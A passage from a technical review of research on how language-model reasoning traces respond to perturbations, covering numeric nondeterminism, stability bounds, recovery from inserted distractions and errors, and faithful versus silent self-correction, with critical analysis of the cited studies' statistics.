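When the most probable token is well ahead of the others, a small shift does not change which token is chosen. The deviation therefore does not carry forward through the text, though the intermediate values stored by the software may still differ.

Sampling restores some smoothness, because the probabilities change gradually. Suppose that, while the two texts are still identical, a perturbation moves at most a share η of the probability from some tokens to others at each step. If the random draws are matched as closely as possible, the two runs produce the same first n tokens with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. For η = 0.001, this lower bound is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Even a very smooth model can therefore produce different long traces, so a useful bound would have to concern the distribution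 of answers.

### Rounding differences

Rounding errors are among the smallest perturbations a computer can produce, but they can greatly change long traces. Yuan and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across these set-ups for two number formats, BF16 (16 bits) and FP32 (32 bits). For length, it shows the average of the standard deviations for each problem in the benchmark.

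| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.60 | 9,349 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 0.12 | 139 |

The abstract describes the top row as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the best and worst set-ups differed by more.

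AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Over 30 independent attempts, the standard deviation of accuracy can be at most 9.1 percentage points, the same as for the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses. The 9.15 points is close to that maximum, so changing the hardware scattered this model's accuracy about as much as fresh random attempts could have, although an estimate from 12 set-ups is rough.

On MATH500, the results look unstable by token distance but much more stable by accuracy. In BF16, the output text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Some answers may still have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with little net effect on accuracy. The ordinary model in the third row varied much less than the reasoning models, partly because its answers were shorter.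 Yuan and colleagues limited it to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models.

Using FP32 throughout doubles memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes another approach from Thinking Machines Lab that makes results independent of the batch size but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. Results can still differ between processor types, and the paper proposes ReproFuse to remove that difference too.

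Such methods let an experimenter produce a reference run that repeats exactly. But that run may not be typical, since another processor might have produced a different one. Resampling gives a fairer comparison because it shows the range of undisturbed runs.

### A theorem about longer chains

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, apply the contraction argument to reasoning. In their ICLR 2026 paper, the question is a vector x, and a function f computes each hidden state from the previous one and the question, starting with h₁ = f(0, x). They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there are constants γ and C with

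‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

for all states and questions. A perturbation δ of the question remains in place at every step. This is the earlier bound with L = γ and ε = C‖δ‖. Their theorem limits the deviation after K steps to

(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible ratio between the deviation after the first step and the perturbation. They assume that γ is below 1. If the output may deviate by at most R, the guarantee for an endless chain then covers perturbations up to R(1 − γ)/C.

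Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation but never eliminates it. The bound doesn't support the claim of a reduction. It falls with K only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ), but both chains start from the same zero state, so the first deviation is at most C‖δ‖ and A is at most C. The bound therefore rises with K, or stays constant if γ is zero. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, for example, the bound is 1.5 times the perturbation after one step, 1.75 times after two, and close to twice after many.

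The second conclusion is plausible, since a sufficiently different question should get a different answer. But an upper limit above zero can't prove it, because the actual deviation may be much smaller than the limit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then calculate the constants for linear self-attention, a single layer of a simplified transformer (the standard architecture of language models) without the softmax function that normally converts attention scores into weights. If the input vector has length at most Rₓ and the state has length at most Rₕ, then

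γ ≤ √(η² + 4s²Rₓ²Rₕ²) and C ≤ η + sRₕ²

Here η is the share of the old values that the layer retains, and s depends on the training data. Longer vectors raise both limits and so reduce the size of perturbation that the theorem can guarantee is harmless. In the experiments on real models, input vectors had lengths of roughly 40 to 120 and hidden states of 140 to 190. Even with the smallest of these values, the formula guarantees a γ below 1 only if s is below 0.00009. The simplified model also passes its state directly to the next step, without choosing any tokens.

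The experiments tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same question with many different prompts and measured the normalised entropy of the answers, which is zero when all the answers agree. The entropy's correlation was 0.619 with the spread of the prompts' embeddings, 0.506 with the length of the input vector and 0.229 with the length of the hidden state. The last of these corresponds to only about 5% of the variance.

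These results confirm that more varied prompts tend to produce more varied answers. They can't confirm the theorem, because it bounds the distance between hidden states, not how often answers agree. They don't establish that γ is below 1 either. The paper also estimates γ from real models and datasets, but an estimate from sampled runs can't rule out a pair of states with a larger ratio.

In another test, the models had to reason in exactly K steps, with K ranging from 1 to 16. Their answers varied less as K increased, until the variation levelled off. This is better evidence than the theorem that longer reasoning helps. Part of the effect could come from the models being more accurate when they take more steps, because right answers to a question agree with each other while wrong ones can differ.

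*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of language models. This is evidence against assuming contraction in general, because nearby runs of a chaotic system separate exponentially at first. Their divergence can still be bounded, however, because the runs may remain inside a limited region. If B is large enough, two runs could become unrelated and still satisfy the bound.

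### Steps without tokens

Some models reason in hidden vectors and write no intermediate text, so token choice doesn't interrupt the process. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two such methods, CODI and COCONUT. Both used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and took six hidden steps on school mathematics problems. They describe CODI as contracting and COCONUT as expanding, based on a measure computed from a single run:

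λ(t) = ln(‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖)

where zₜ is the hidden state at step t. A negative value means that the steps are getting shorter. If the same function produced each state from the previous one, λ would show how much that function stretches the gap between two consecutive states. But this covers only the direction in which the run is moving, and a deviation in another direction could grow while the steps shrink. With only six steps, the labels "stable" and "unstable" are also rather strong.

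Duraipandian and colleagues tested perturbations more directly by adding random noise to the input embeddings and comparing the hidden states with those of the undisturbed run. They report these results for versions of COCONUT and CODI with extra supervision of the hidden steps. COCONUT diverged more than CODI at all three noise levels, relative to the size of the undisturbed states. They attribute this to COCONUT's smaller states, which make the same absolute deviation look larger, so the choice between absolute and relative distance affects the comparison. At the two lower noise levels, runs with wrong answers diverged more than runs with correct answers.

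### Amplification across layers

A deviation can also grow or shrink from layer to layer while a model computes a single token. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names or number formats (for example, "$5" to "5 dollars") in school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B solved the original but not the altered version in 45.1% of 677 pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%.

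These rates look high compared with Golsefid's results, in which no model collapsed under paraphrases or formatting changes. But the studies tested different models, and Han and colleagues count only answers that changed from right to wrong. Without the number that changed from wrong to right, the rates don't show how far accuracy fell.

To follow the deviation, Han and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and altered questions. In Mistral, the divergence was about 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. The final-layer ratio partly reflects measuring where the model gives its answer, since different answers require different predictions there, so the smaller difference at layer 4 is more informative.

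They also calculated the share of layers, after the first change in the leading token, at which the divergence increased. In Mistral, this share averaged 0.616 for flipped answers and 0.545 for stable ones, and the differences in the other two models were smaller. The share predicted flips only weakly, with an AUC of 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. This may be partly because it counts small and large increases equally.

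Han and colleagues then copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flipped cases for Llama, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. The deviation seems to pass through one place in Llama but to be spread over many in Mistral and Qwen.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) found two patterns in five models given problems with typing errors. In some models, the deviation rises early and then shrinks in the middle layers. In others, it grows towards the output, and this pattern is stronger in larger models of the same family. The layers where restoring the original states brought back the right answer were not the ones that deviated most. A large distance at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the damage occurs there.

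### Whether correct answers are more stable

Stability would be more useful as a warning sign if correct answers survived perturbation more often than wrong ones. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested this without altering any text. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, had the same model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the original answer again. For three of their five models, the table gives the percentage of original answers that recurred, first for correct answers and then for wrong ones. The averages cover only problems on which a model gave both correct and wrong answers.

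| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0 / 22.3 | 55.4 / 14.0 | 45.0 / 37.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 79.3 / 49.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8 / 56.7 | 82.8 / 39.0 | 81.2 / 54.7 |

Correct answers returned more often than incorrect ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Iwase and colleagues use this difference to weight votes among several traces. Their method used a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which ordinary majority voting levels off.

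Some of the difference would appear even if the prefix had no influence. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and each of two wrong answers a quarter of the time. A fresh attempt would then repeat a right answer with probability 0.5 but a wrong one with probability 0.25, because the wrong answers are split between two values. Iwase and colleagues also find the difference on hard problems, including those that a model usually gets wrong. This split is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, although wrong answers to hard problems can also be split among many values.

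An answer's return is still only moderate evidence that the answer is correct. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, its return raises that chance to 95.5 / (95.5 + 61.7), or 61%, using GPT-OSS-120B's figures for AIME 2025. The gap between the return rates of correct and wrong answers is largest for Nemotron3-30B on Brumo 2025, where 75.6% of correct answers and 15.3% of wrong ones returned, and the same calculation gives 83%.

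GPT-OSS-120B also repeated its wrong answers more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on all four benchmarks. The averages cover different problems for each model, so the difference may arise because the larger model's remaining mistakes are on harder problems. But the result fits the misread price example, in which a model makes the same error every time.

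## Recoverability after a distraction

By Or's definition, a system has recovered once its drift score falls back below a threshold. This happened in about 3% of the episodes where his monitor detected drift. Li and Goyal count a model as recovered if it gives the right answer. A stricter definition would require the model to return to the reasoning it had begun before the disturbance.

These can occur separately in the pen problem. After the false step "4 × 3 = 14", a model might spot the error, correct the product to 12 and subtract it from 20, returning to its original reasoning. It might instead leave the multiplication uncorrected and subtract 3 dollars from 20 four times, which also gives 8. Or, after the sentence about the Danube, it might write several coherent paragraphs about rivers. A drift score that compares each paragraph with the one before would soon be low, even though the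 model had abandoned the pen problem.

Li and Goyal score both ways of reaching 8 as recovery, although they describe their test as measuring whether a model can backtrack and continue its original reasoning.

### A distraction from another problem

The test begins with a question that the model has already answered correctly. Li and Goyal keep the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of that trace and add a new line beginning "Wait. Let me think". After this they paste the first fifth of the same model's trace on a different question, and the model writes the rest:

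(r, a) ~ M( · | q, [own opening, distraction])

Here M is the model, q is the original question, r is the continuation, and a is the answer. A model that carries on with the distraction will solve the wrong problem, so there is no need to check whether the inserted text is misleading.

The main results come from 200 mathematics questions that each of the 15 models had solved in all eight attempts. The recovery rates at each position are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits one continuation per question. A rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The table gives the results, in percent, for nine of the models.

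| Model | Benchmark average | Recovery, all positions | Inserted at the start | At 20% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 68.0 | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
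| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Recovery averages 74.9% across all 15 models. Benchmark scores seem to have very little relationship with recovery. The correlation between benchmark average and recovery is −0.20, and it is close to zero without LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. On programming questions, where recovery averages 59.1%, the correlation is −0.39 across 14 models. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that models with stronger benchmark results are often more fragile.

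Models that write longer traces also receive longer distractions, but two further tests make it unlikely that this is the main reason for the gaps in recovery rates. When Li and Goyal took the distractions from five other models, AM-Thinking-32B recovered in 33.9% of cases and Qwen3-1.7B in 97.5%, almost the same as before.

Another version of the test doubled the distraction to two-fifths of a trace, using a separate sample of questions for each model. Across the four positions tested in both versions, average recovery fell only from 51% to 47%. It fell 14 percentage points for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but did not fall for AM-Thinking-32B or Qwen3-1.7B.

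Recovery is lower on these separate samples because they include questions that a model solves only some of the time. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 41% of cases on questions it had solved just once in eight attempts. Li and Goyal kept the opening of a successful attempt, which gave the model a good start. Recovery should therefore be compared with accuracy on new continuations of the same opening without the distraction, rather than with accuracy from the question alone.

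These models date from 2025. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) includes a newer open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, and tests distraction by adding irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction problem. Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved every problem even with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% accuracy with 64 of them. Here too, reasoning models were not consistently better than ordinary ones. But the irrelevant rules were in the question, so the result doesn't show how well Qwen3.5-9B would recover from distracting text inside its own reasoning.

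### The opening of the trace

Recovery averages 56% when the distraction comes at the start, 77% when it comes after a fifth of the trace, and about 80% at later positions. The increase from 56% to 77% surprised Li and Goyal, because models mostly restate the question in their opening and do little problem-solving there. Li and Goyal suspected that this restatement gives the model something to return to, so they repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original trace.

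At the starting position, average recovery rose from 56% to 85%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B went from 21% to 74.5%.

The results at the other positions are harder to interpret. A trace cut at 20% or later should already contain its first paragraph, so keeping that paragraph should change little. Yet R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 28 points at 20%, while at 80%, 11 of the 15 models did worse and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points. Something else probably changed between the two tests, and the paper doesn't explain what. The text also gives an average above 83.5% for all models except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, but in the table QwQ-32B averages 79.0%, slightly less than before.

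The gain at the start is large enough to take seriously, but it may not come only from restating the question. The first paragraph can also contain a plan. Without that paragraph, the only question restated in the trace is the wrong one, because the distraction is the opening of a trace for a different question. Inserting only a restatement of the original question would show how much of the gain comes from restating it.

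### Unhelpful thoughts with nothing before them

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed all their insertions at the start, so the model had no reasoning of its own to go back to. They used four kinds of text:

- rambling that contains nothing about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question (say, five pens instead of four)
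- reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer.

The main experiments used R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Yang and colleagues first showed the models each text and asked whether it was helpful. The large models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. All the models had trouble with wrong solutions and judged them less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch.

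When the same texts appeared inside the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for all four kinds of text, by as much as 92% of its original value. The models could recognise a text as useless and still follow it. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recovered from errors that it was bad at locating.

The largest drops partly reflect how complete the inserted text was. A full wrong solution ends with a final answer, so the model can stop reasoning and repeat it. Yang and colleagues also tested shortened versions. When they inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Larger models also had no advantage in the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families, and they often did worse.

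Von Recum and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models are generally more robust. The position of the insertion may explain much of the disagreement. In Li and Goyal's results, the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters recover in 44%, 48.5% and 21% of cases when the distraction comes at the start. When it comes 80% of the way through the reasoning, they recover in 62%, 80.5% and 88.5%. The largest model therefore has the lowest recovery rate of the three at the start but the highest at 80%. Von Recum and colleagues never intervened before t = 0.1, when the trace usually already contains some of the model's own reasoning.

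Yang and colleagues also read 60 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model had received a short irrelevant opening. Of the 30 that ended in a right answer:

- 16 recognised that the reasoning was about another question
- 9 never recovered in the reasoning trace, but solved the problem afterwards in the reply to the user
- 5 were lucky guesses, for example on multiple-choice questions.

All 30 count as recoveries by accuracy, but only 16 are recoveries in the strict sense. In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued with the inserted topic.

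In 29 of the failures, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only checked individual steps of the wrong problem and did not check whether it was solving the right one. Doubt probably helps a model recover only when it leads the model to return to the original question.

Prompting for doubt had mixed results. An extra instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Even with the larger gains, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. In Li and Goyal's test, "Wait. Let me think" comes before the distraction, so the change of subject reads like the model's own correction. This may make the distraction more convincing,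 though they didn't test a version without the phrase.

### Different results from the same models

Most models looked nearly immune in von Recum and colleagues' plots, and Li and Goyal also tested five of those models. The table compares the five models' percentage recovery on mathematics. The first column averages recovery across the five positions where von Recum and colleagues tested the unrelated opening, a single sentence. The other two columns come from Li and Goyal.

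| Model | One unrelated sentence | A fifth of an unrelated trace | A fifth of a trace, not at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.5 | 73.5 | 79.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.7 | 69.8 | 82.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.0 | 81.4 | 85.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.9 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| Average | 93.4 | 73.0 | 79.7 |

The gap averages about 20 points. Leaving out the insertions at the start, which von Recum and colleagues didn't use, reduces it by about a third.

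Scoring makes the gap look larger still in the plots, which show majority robustness (at least five right answers out of eight). Suppose every continuation succeeds with probability 0.797, QwQ-32B's average in Li and Goyal's test. The probabilities of exactly five, six, seven and eight right answers are then

C(8, 5) × 0.797⁵ × 0.203³ = 0.151

C(8, 6) × 0.797⁶ × 0.203² = 0.296

C(8, 7) × 0.797⁷ × 0.203 = 0.332

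0.797⁸ = 0.163

and they add up to 0.94. A model that fails one time in five would therefore score 94%. The majority rule moves high rates towards 100% and low ones towards 0%, so it shrinks differences near the ends of the scale and enlarges those in the middle. Under the same assumption, 69.8% becomes 80%, 60.6% stays at about 61%, and AM-Thinking-32B's 33.4% drops to 9%.

The assumption matters because some traces may be much harder to recover from than others. If 79.7% of the altered traces always led to the right answer and the rest never did, majority robustness would also be 79.7%.

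However, scoring can't explain the gap in the table, since von Recum and colleagues' figures there appear to be rates for single continuations. The choice of questions doesn't explain it either. Li and Goyal's models had solved each question eight times out of eight, while von Recum and colleagues required only one correct solution from each model, so recovery should, if anything, have been easier in Li and Goyal's test.

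The remaining difference is the distraction itself. A sentence about quantum entanglement stands out in an algebra problem, and a model can drop it after a line or two. A fifth of a real reasoning trace is much longer and is fluent mathematics in the model's own style. Doubling the length of this inserted text made little difference to most models, but that is a much smaller change than going from one sentence to a fifth of a trace.

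A distractor's similarity to the question could matter more than its length. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models become less accurate and reason for longer as a distractor gets more similar to the question, whereas a longer distractor doesn't lead to longer output. These distractors were in the context, not in the reasoning, so the evidence is indirect. An experiment that varied length and similarity separately inside the reasoning trace would be more useful.

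QwQ-32B's recovery oddly declines when a single unrelated sentence comes later, but it rises when Li and Goyal's longer distractions come later. This difference between the studies remains unexplained.

### Early insertions and late instability

Early insertions usually do the most harm, yet Chen and colleagues found that late peaks of instability are more often followed by a wrong answer than early ones. These findings are compatible. Li and Goyal choose where to insert a disturbance in a trace that had been heading for the right answer. Chen and colleagues observe peaks in unaltered traces, where the position of a peak depends on how the reasoning was already going.

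A late peak in uncertainty may be a symptom of a much earlier mistake. According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model's uncertainty rises sharply where its reasoning first fails and stays higher in the invalid steps that follow. If a trace goes wrong 30% of the way through and its peak is equally likely to fall anywhere after that, the peak will come 65% of the way through on average, compared with 50% for a sound trace whose peak is equally likely to fall anywhere. Failed traces would then have later peaks on average, even though the late peaks caused none of the failures.

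Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a late peak leaves too little time to recover, though they point out that this is an intuition, not a proof. It may well hold under their limit of 128 tokens. Li and Goyal allowed about 32,000 tokens, so even a model distracted near the end of its original trace usually had plenty of room to recover.

A model distracted late also has most of a correct solution in its prefix to return to, while a model distracted at the start has more tokens left. Whether the earlier work or the remaining tokens matter more probably depends on the token limit, and a late distraction could be more harmful when the limit is tight. Neither study varied the limit.

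### How training affects recovery

Li and Goyal also fine-tuned models to find out why recovery varies so much. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. All the traces ended in correct answers. AM-Thinking-32B particularly interested them because it performs as well as the other two teachers on benchmarks but recovers much less often.

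The teacher model's weakness carried over to its students. After 300 training steps, they recovered from distractions significantly less often than the other students, although their ordinary accuracy was similar. Li and Goyal repeated the comparison with 7-billion-parameter models and found a significant difference in recovery at every checkpoint.

The training data had no wrong answers, so they can't have transmitted the weakness. Li and Goyal attribute the weakness to the teacher's style of reasoning. They didn't identify the feature responsible, but one possibility is that AM-Thinking-32B's traces rarely abandon a line of reasoning or go back to the question, so a student trained on them would see few examples of doing either.

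Li and Goyal then used reinforcement learning to train the AM-Thinking students from step 400, when further fine-tuning had stopped helping. Recovery rose by between 15.3% and 28.9%, while benchmark accuracy rose by between 5.4% and 7.6%, and the students caught up with the other teachers' students.

Results from the ready-made models offer some support for this. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, which are versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning, recover in 82.4% and 88.0% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the original. But AM-Thinking-32B also went through reinforcement learning after distillation and has the second-worst recovery of the 15 models, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery.

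Li and Goyal suggest, but do not test, that reinforcement learning helps because the model is exposed to its own failed attempts and rewarded for recovering. The reward they describe depends on the final answer, so it doesn't specifically reward leaving a distraction. *Lost in the Noise* tests a reward aimed at distraction. With this reward, distracted reasoning became steadily rarer during training, and final accuracy was higher than with a reward for correct answers alone.

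LIMO-32B's developers trained it on only 817 carefully selected examples. In a last experiment, Li and Goyal trained some 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or about 800 examples of this kind, and others on 8,000 or more. Recovery varied widely between checkpoints with nearly the same benchmark score when the dataset was small, but hardly varied when it was large. LIMO-32B's 29.3% may therefore depend partly on which checkpoint its developers happened to release.

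### Using correct help

A model could pass the recovery test by ignoring everything that another writer inserts. For such a model,

P(a | q, own text, inserted text) = P(a | q, own text)

so no distraction could harm it, but no correction could help it. Li and Goyal therefore ran a companion test, which they call guidability. They chose questions that a model solves at most once in eight attempts, and placed part of a correct trace from a stronger model at the start of its reasoning. The stronger models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, and the excerpts covered 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their traces. Li and Goyal excluded the five best models, which had too few unsolved questions.

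On the mathematics questions that all ten remaining models find this difficult, the best score is only 9.2%, by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Even with four-fifths of the stronger model's trace, it solves 14.2%. Some of these successes may not be due to the help, since a model could already have solved some of the questions once in eight attempts.

Models score higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, on their own sets of difficult questions. But on average, 18.6% of the inserted excerpts already contain the right answer. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B receives 80% of a trace, the excerpt contains the right answer in 46.2% of cases and the model answers correctly in 43.0%, so it must sometimes discard a correct answer it was given.

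In programming, the best score on shared questions is 47.3%, though Li and Goyal doubt that models really continue the reasoning. DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 36.7% of its difficult questions when they ended the reasoning right after the excerpt and made the model answer, and only 37.3% when they let it reason further.

Li and Goyal considered whether the models are unable to work with text written by another model. On questions that the models always solve without an excerpt, accuracy stays between 98.1% and 99.7% when an excerpt is added. This rules out much harm from the other model's text, but a model that ignored the excerpt would score just as well.

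Whether a model that ignores all insertions counts as stable depends on what stability is for. If bounded divergence means staying close to the undisturbed run, the model satisfies it perfectly. But it would also ignore corrections, such as in the pen problem, where it would keep its own 14 after a calculator had returned 12.

Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems without help. If it ignores insertions, it will still solve 60%. If it follows every insertion to the end, its accuracy equals the share of insertions that are right, so following is the better policy once that share exceeds 60%. Ignoring every insertion makes sense when they come from an adversary, but loses most of the benefit when they come from a reliable tool. A recovery rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how well the model uses correct text.

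The guidability scores in mathematics are too low to show whether the models that recover best also ignore the most. Qwen3-1.7B recovers 98.4% of the time and scores 6.1% on guidability on the shared questions, while LIMO-32B recovers 29.3% of the time and scores 8.8%. But OpenThinker3-7B does comparatively well on both, with 85.6% and 9.1%. Reinforcement learning also raised the students' guidability by 8.3% to 8.7% while improving their recovery. A model therefore doesn't have to get worse at accepting help to get better at resisting distractions.

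## Telling recovery from indifference to the trace

A model can reach the right answer after a false step is inserted into its reasoning either by correcting the step or by ignoring it. Experimenters usually count both as recovery, so the high robustness scores in von Recum and colleagues' experiments may partly come from traces that the models didn't need in order to answer correctly.

Suppose a trace contains "4 × 3 = 14" and the model still answers 8. Calling this a recovery requires three premises:

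1. The model used the altered step.
2. The step would have changed the answer if the model had followed it.
3. The model repaired the error.

The model may have worked out the change directly from the question without using the step. The error may also be harmless. If the question offers the options 2, 8 and 15 and the false product is 11, the model will get 9 and probably pick 8 as the nearest option. A new mistake can also cancel the inserted one. If the false product is 14, for example, the model may write "20 − 14 = 8" and reach the right answer without repairing anything.

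### Announced and silent recoveries

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions to school mathematics problems and checked by hand that following each error would lead to a wrong answer. They then read the continuations by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and sorted the recoveries by whether the text identified the error.

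All three models recovered more often when a number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error led to more announced recoveries and fewer silent ones. In the other two models, silent recoveries accounted for most or all of the improvement, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

Silent recoveries are hard to interpret. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four open-weight models. On school mathematics, the three R1-Distill models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong one. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended with $20, but it then gave the user the correct answer, $18. The R1-Distill models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases,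 while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%.

Phan and colleagues call the silent cases hidden self-correction, but the model may have solved the problem again while writing its reply. To rule this out, they hid the question in one test and made the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another, and the pattern persisted in both. Neither test is conclusive, because the reasoning can repeat enough of the question for the model to start again from there, and the opening phrase doesn't force the model to rely on the reasoning.

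### Sorting the continuations

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they added a mistake to one step, had the model continue and checked whether its answer changed. Jia and Mu use a similar procedure but also classify how the model got to its answer. They alter the step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a correct solution and give each continuation one of three labels:

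- silent bypass, if the model reaches the right answer without engaging with the altered step
- self-correction, if it notices the error and repairs it
- error propagation, if it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

Their main model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model with no special training in long reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma solved 7,691 questions in at least three steps, which gave 21,238 labelled continuations. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions, then its error propagation rate, both in percent.

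| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagate more on benchmarks that are harder for the model. Jia and Mu conclude that a written trace is "decorative" on easy tasks and becomes "load-bearing" as the model approaches the limit of its ability.

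Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard have similar accuracy, but Gemma's rate of error propagation is more than three times as high. Jia and Mu also used different kinds of alterations, numerical in GSM8K and verbal in the other two benchmarks.

### Difficulty and the type of change

To separate the two influences, they added verbal changes to GSM8K and numerical changes to some of the harder tasks. This is the comparison for Gemma, with error propagation in percent. Multistep arithmetic is a BIG-Bench Hard task.

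| Change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and operators | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Verbal | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Moving to the harder task adds 60.6 points for numerical changes but only 12.1 points for verbal ones. On multistep arithmetic, the effects of the two types differ by 45.9 points. Difficulty and type of change therefore matter mostly in combination. The model can more easily disregard a wrong claim about the answer than a wrong number, which enters the calculation directly.

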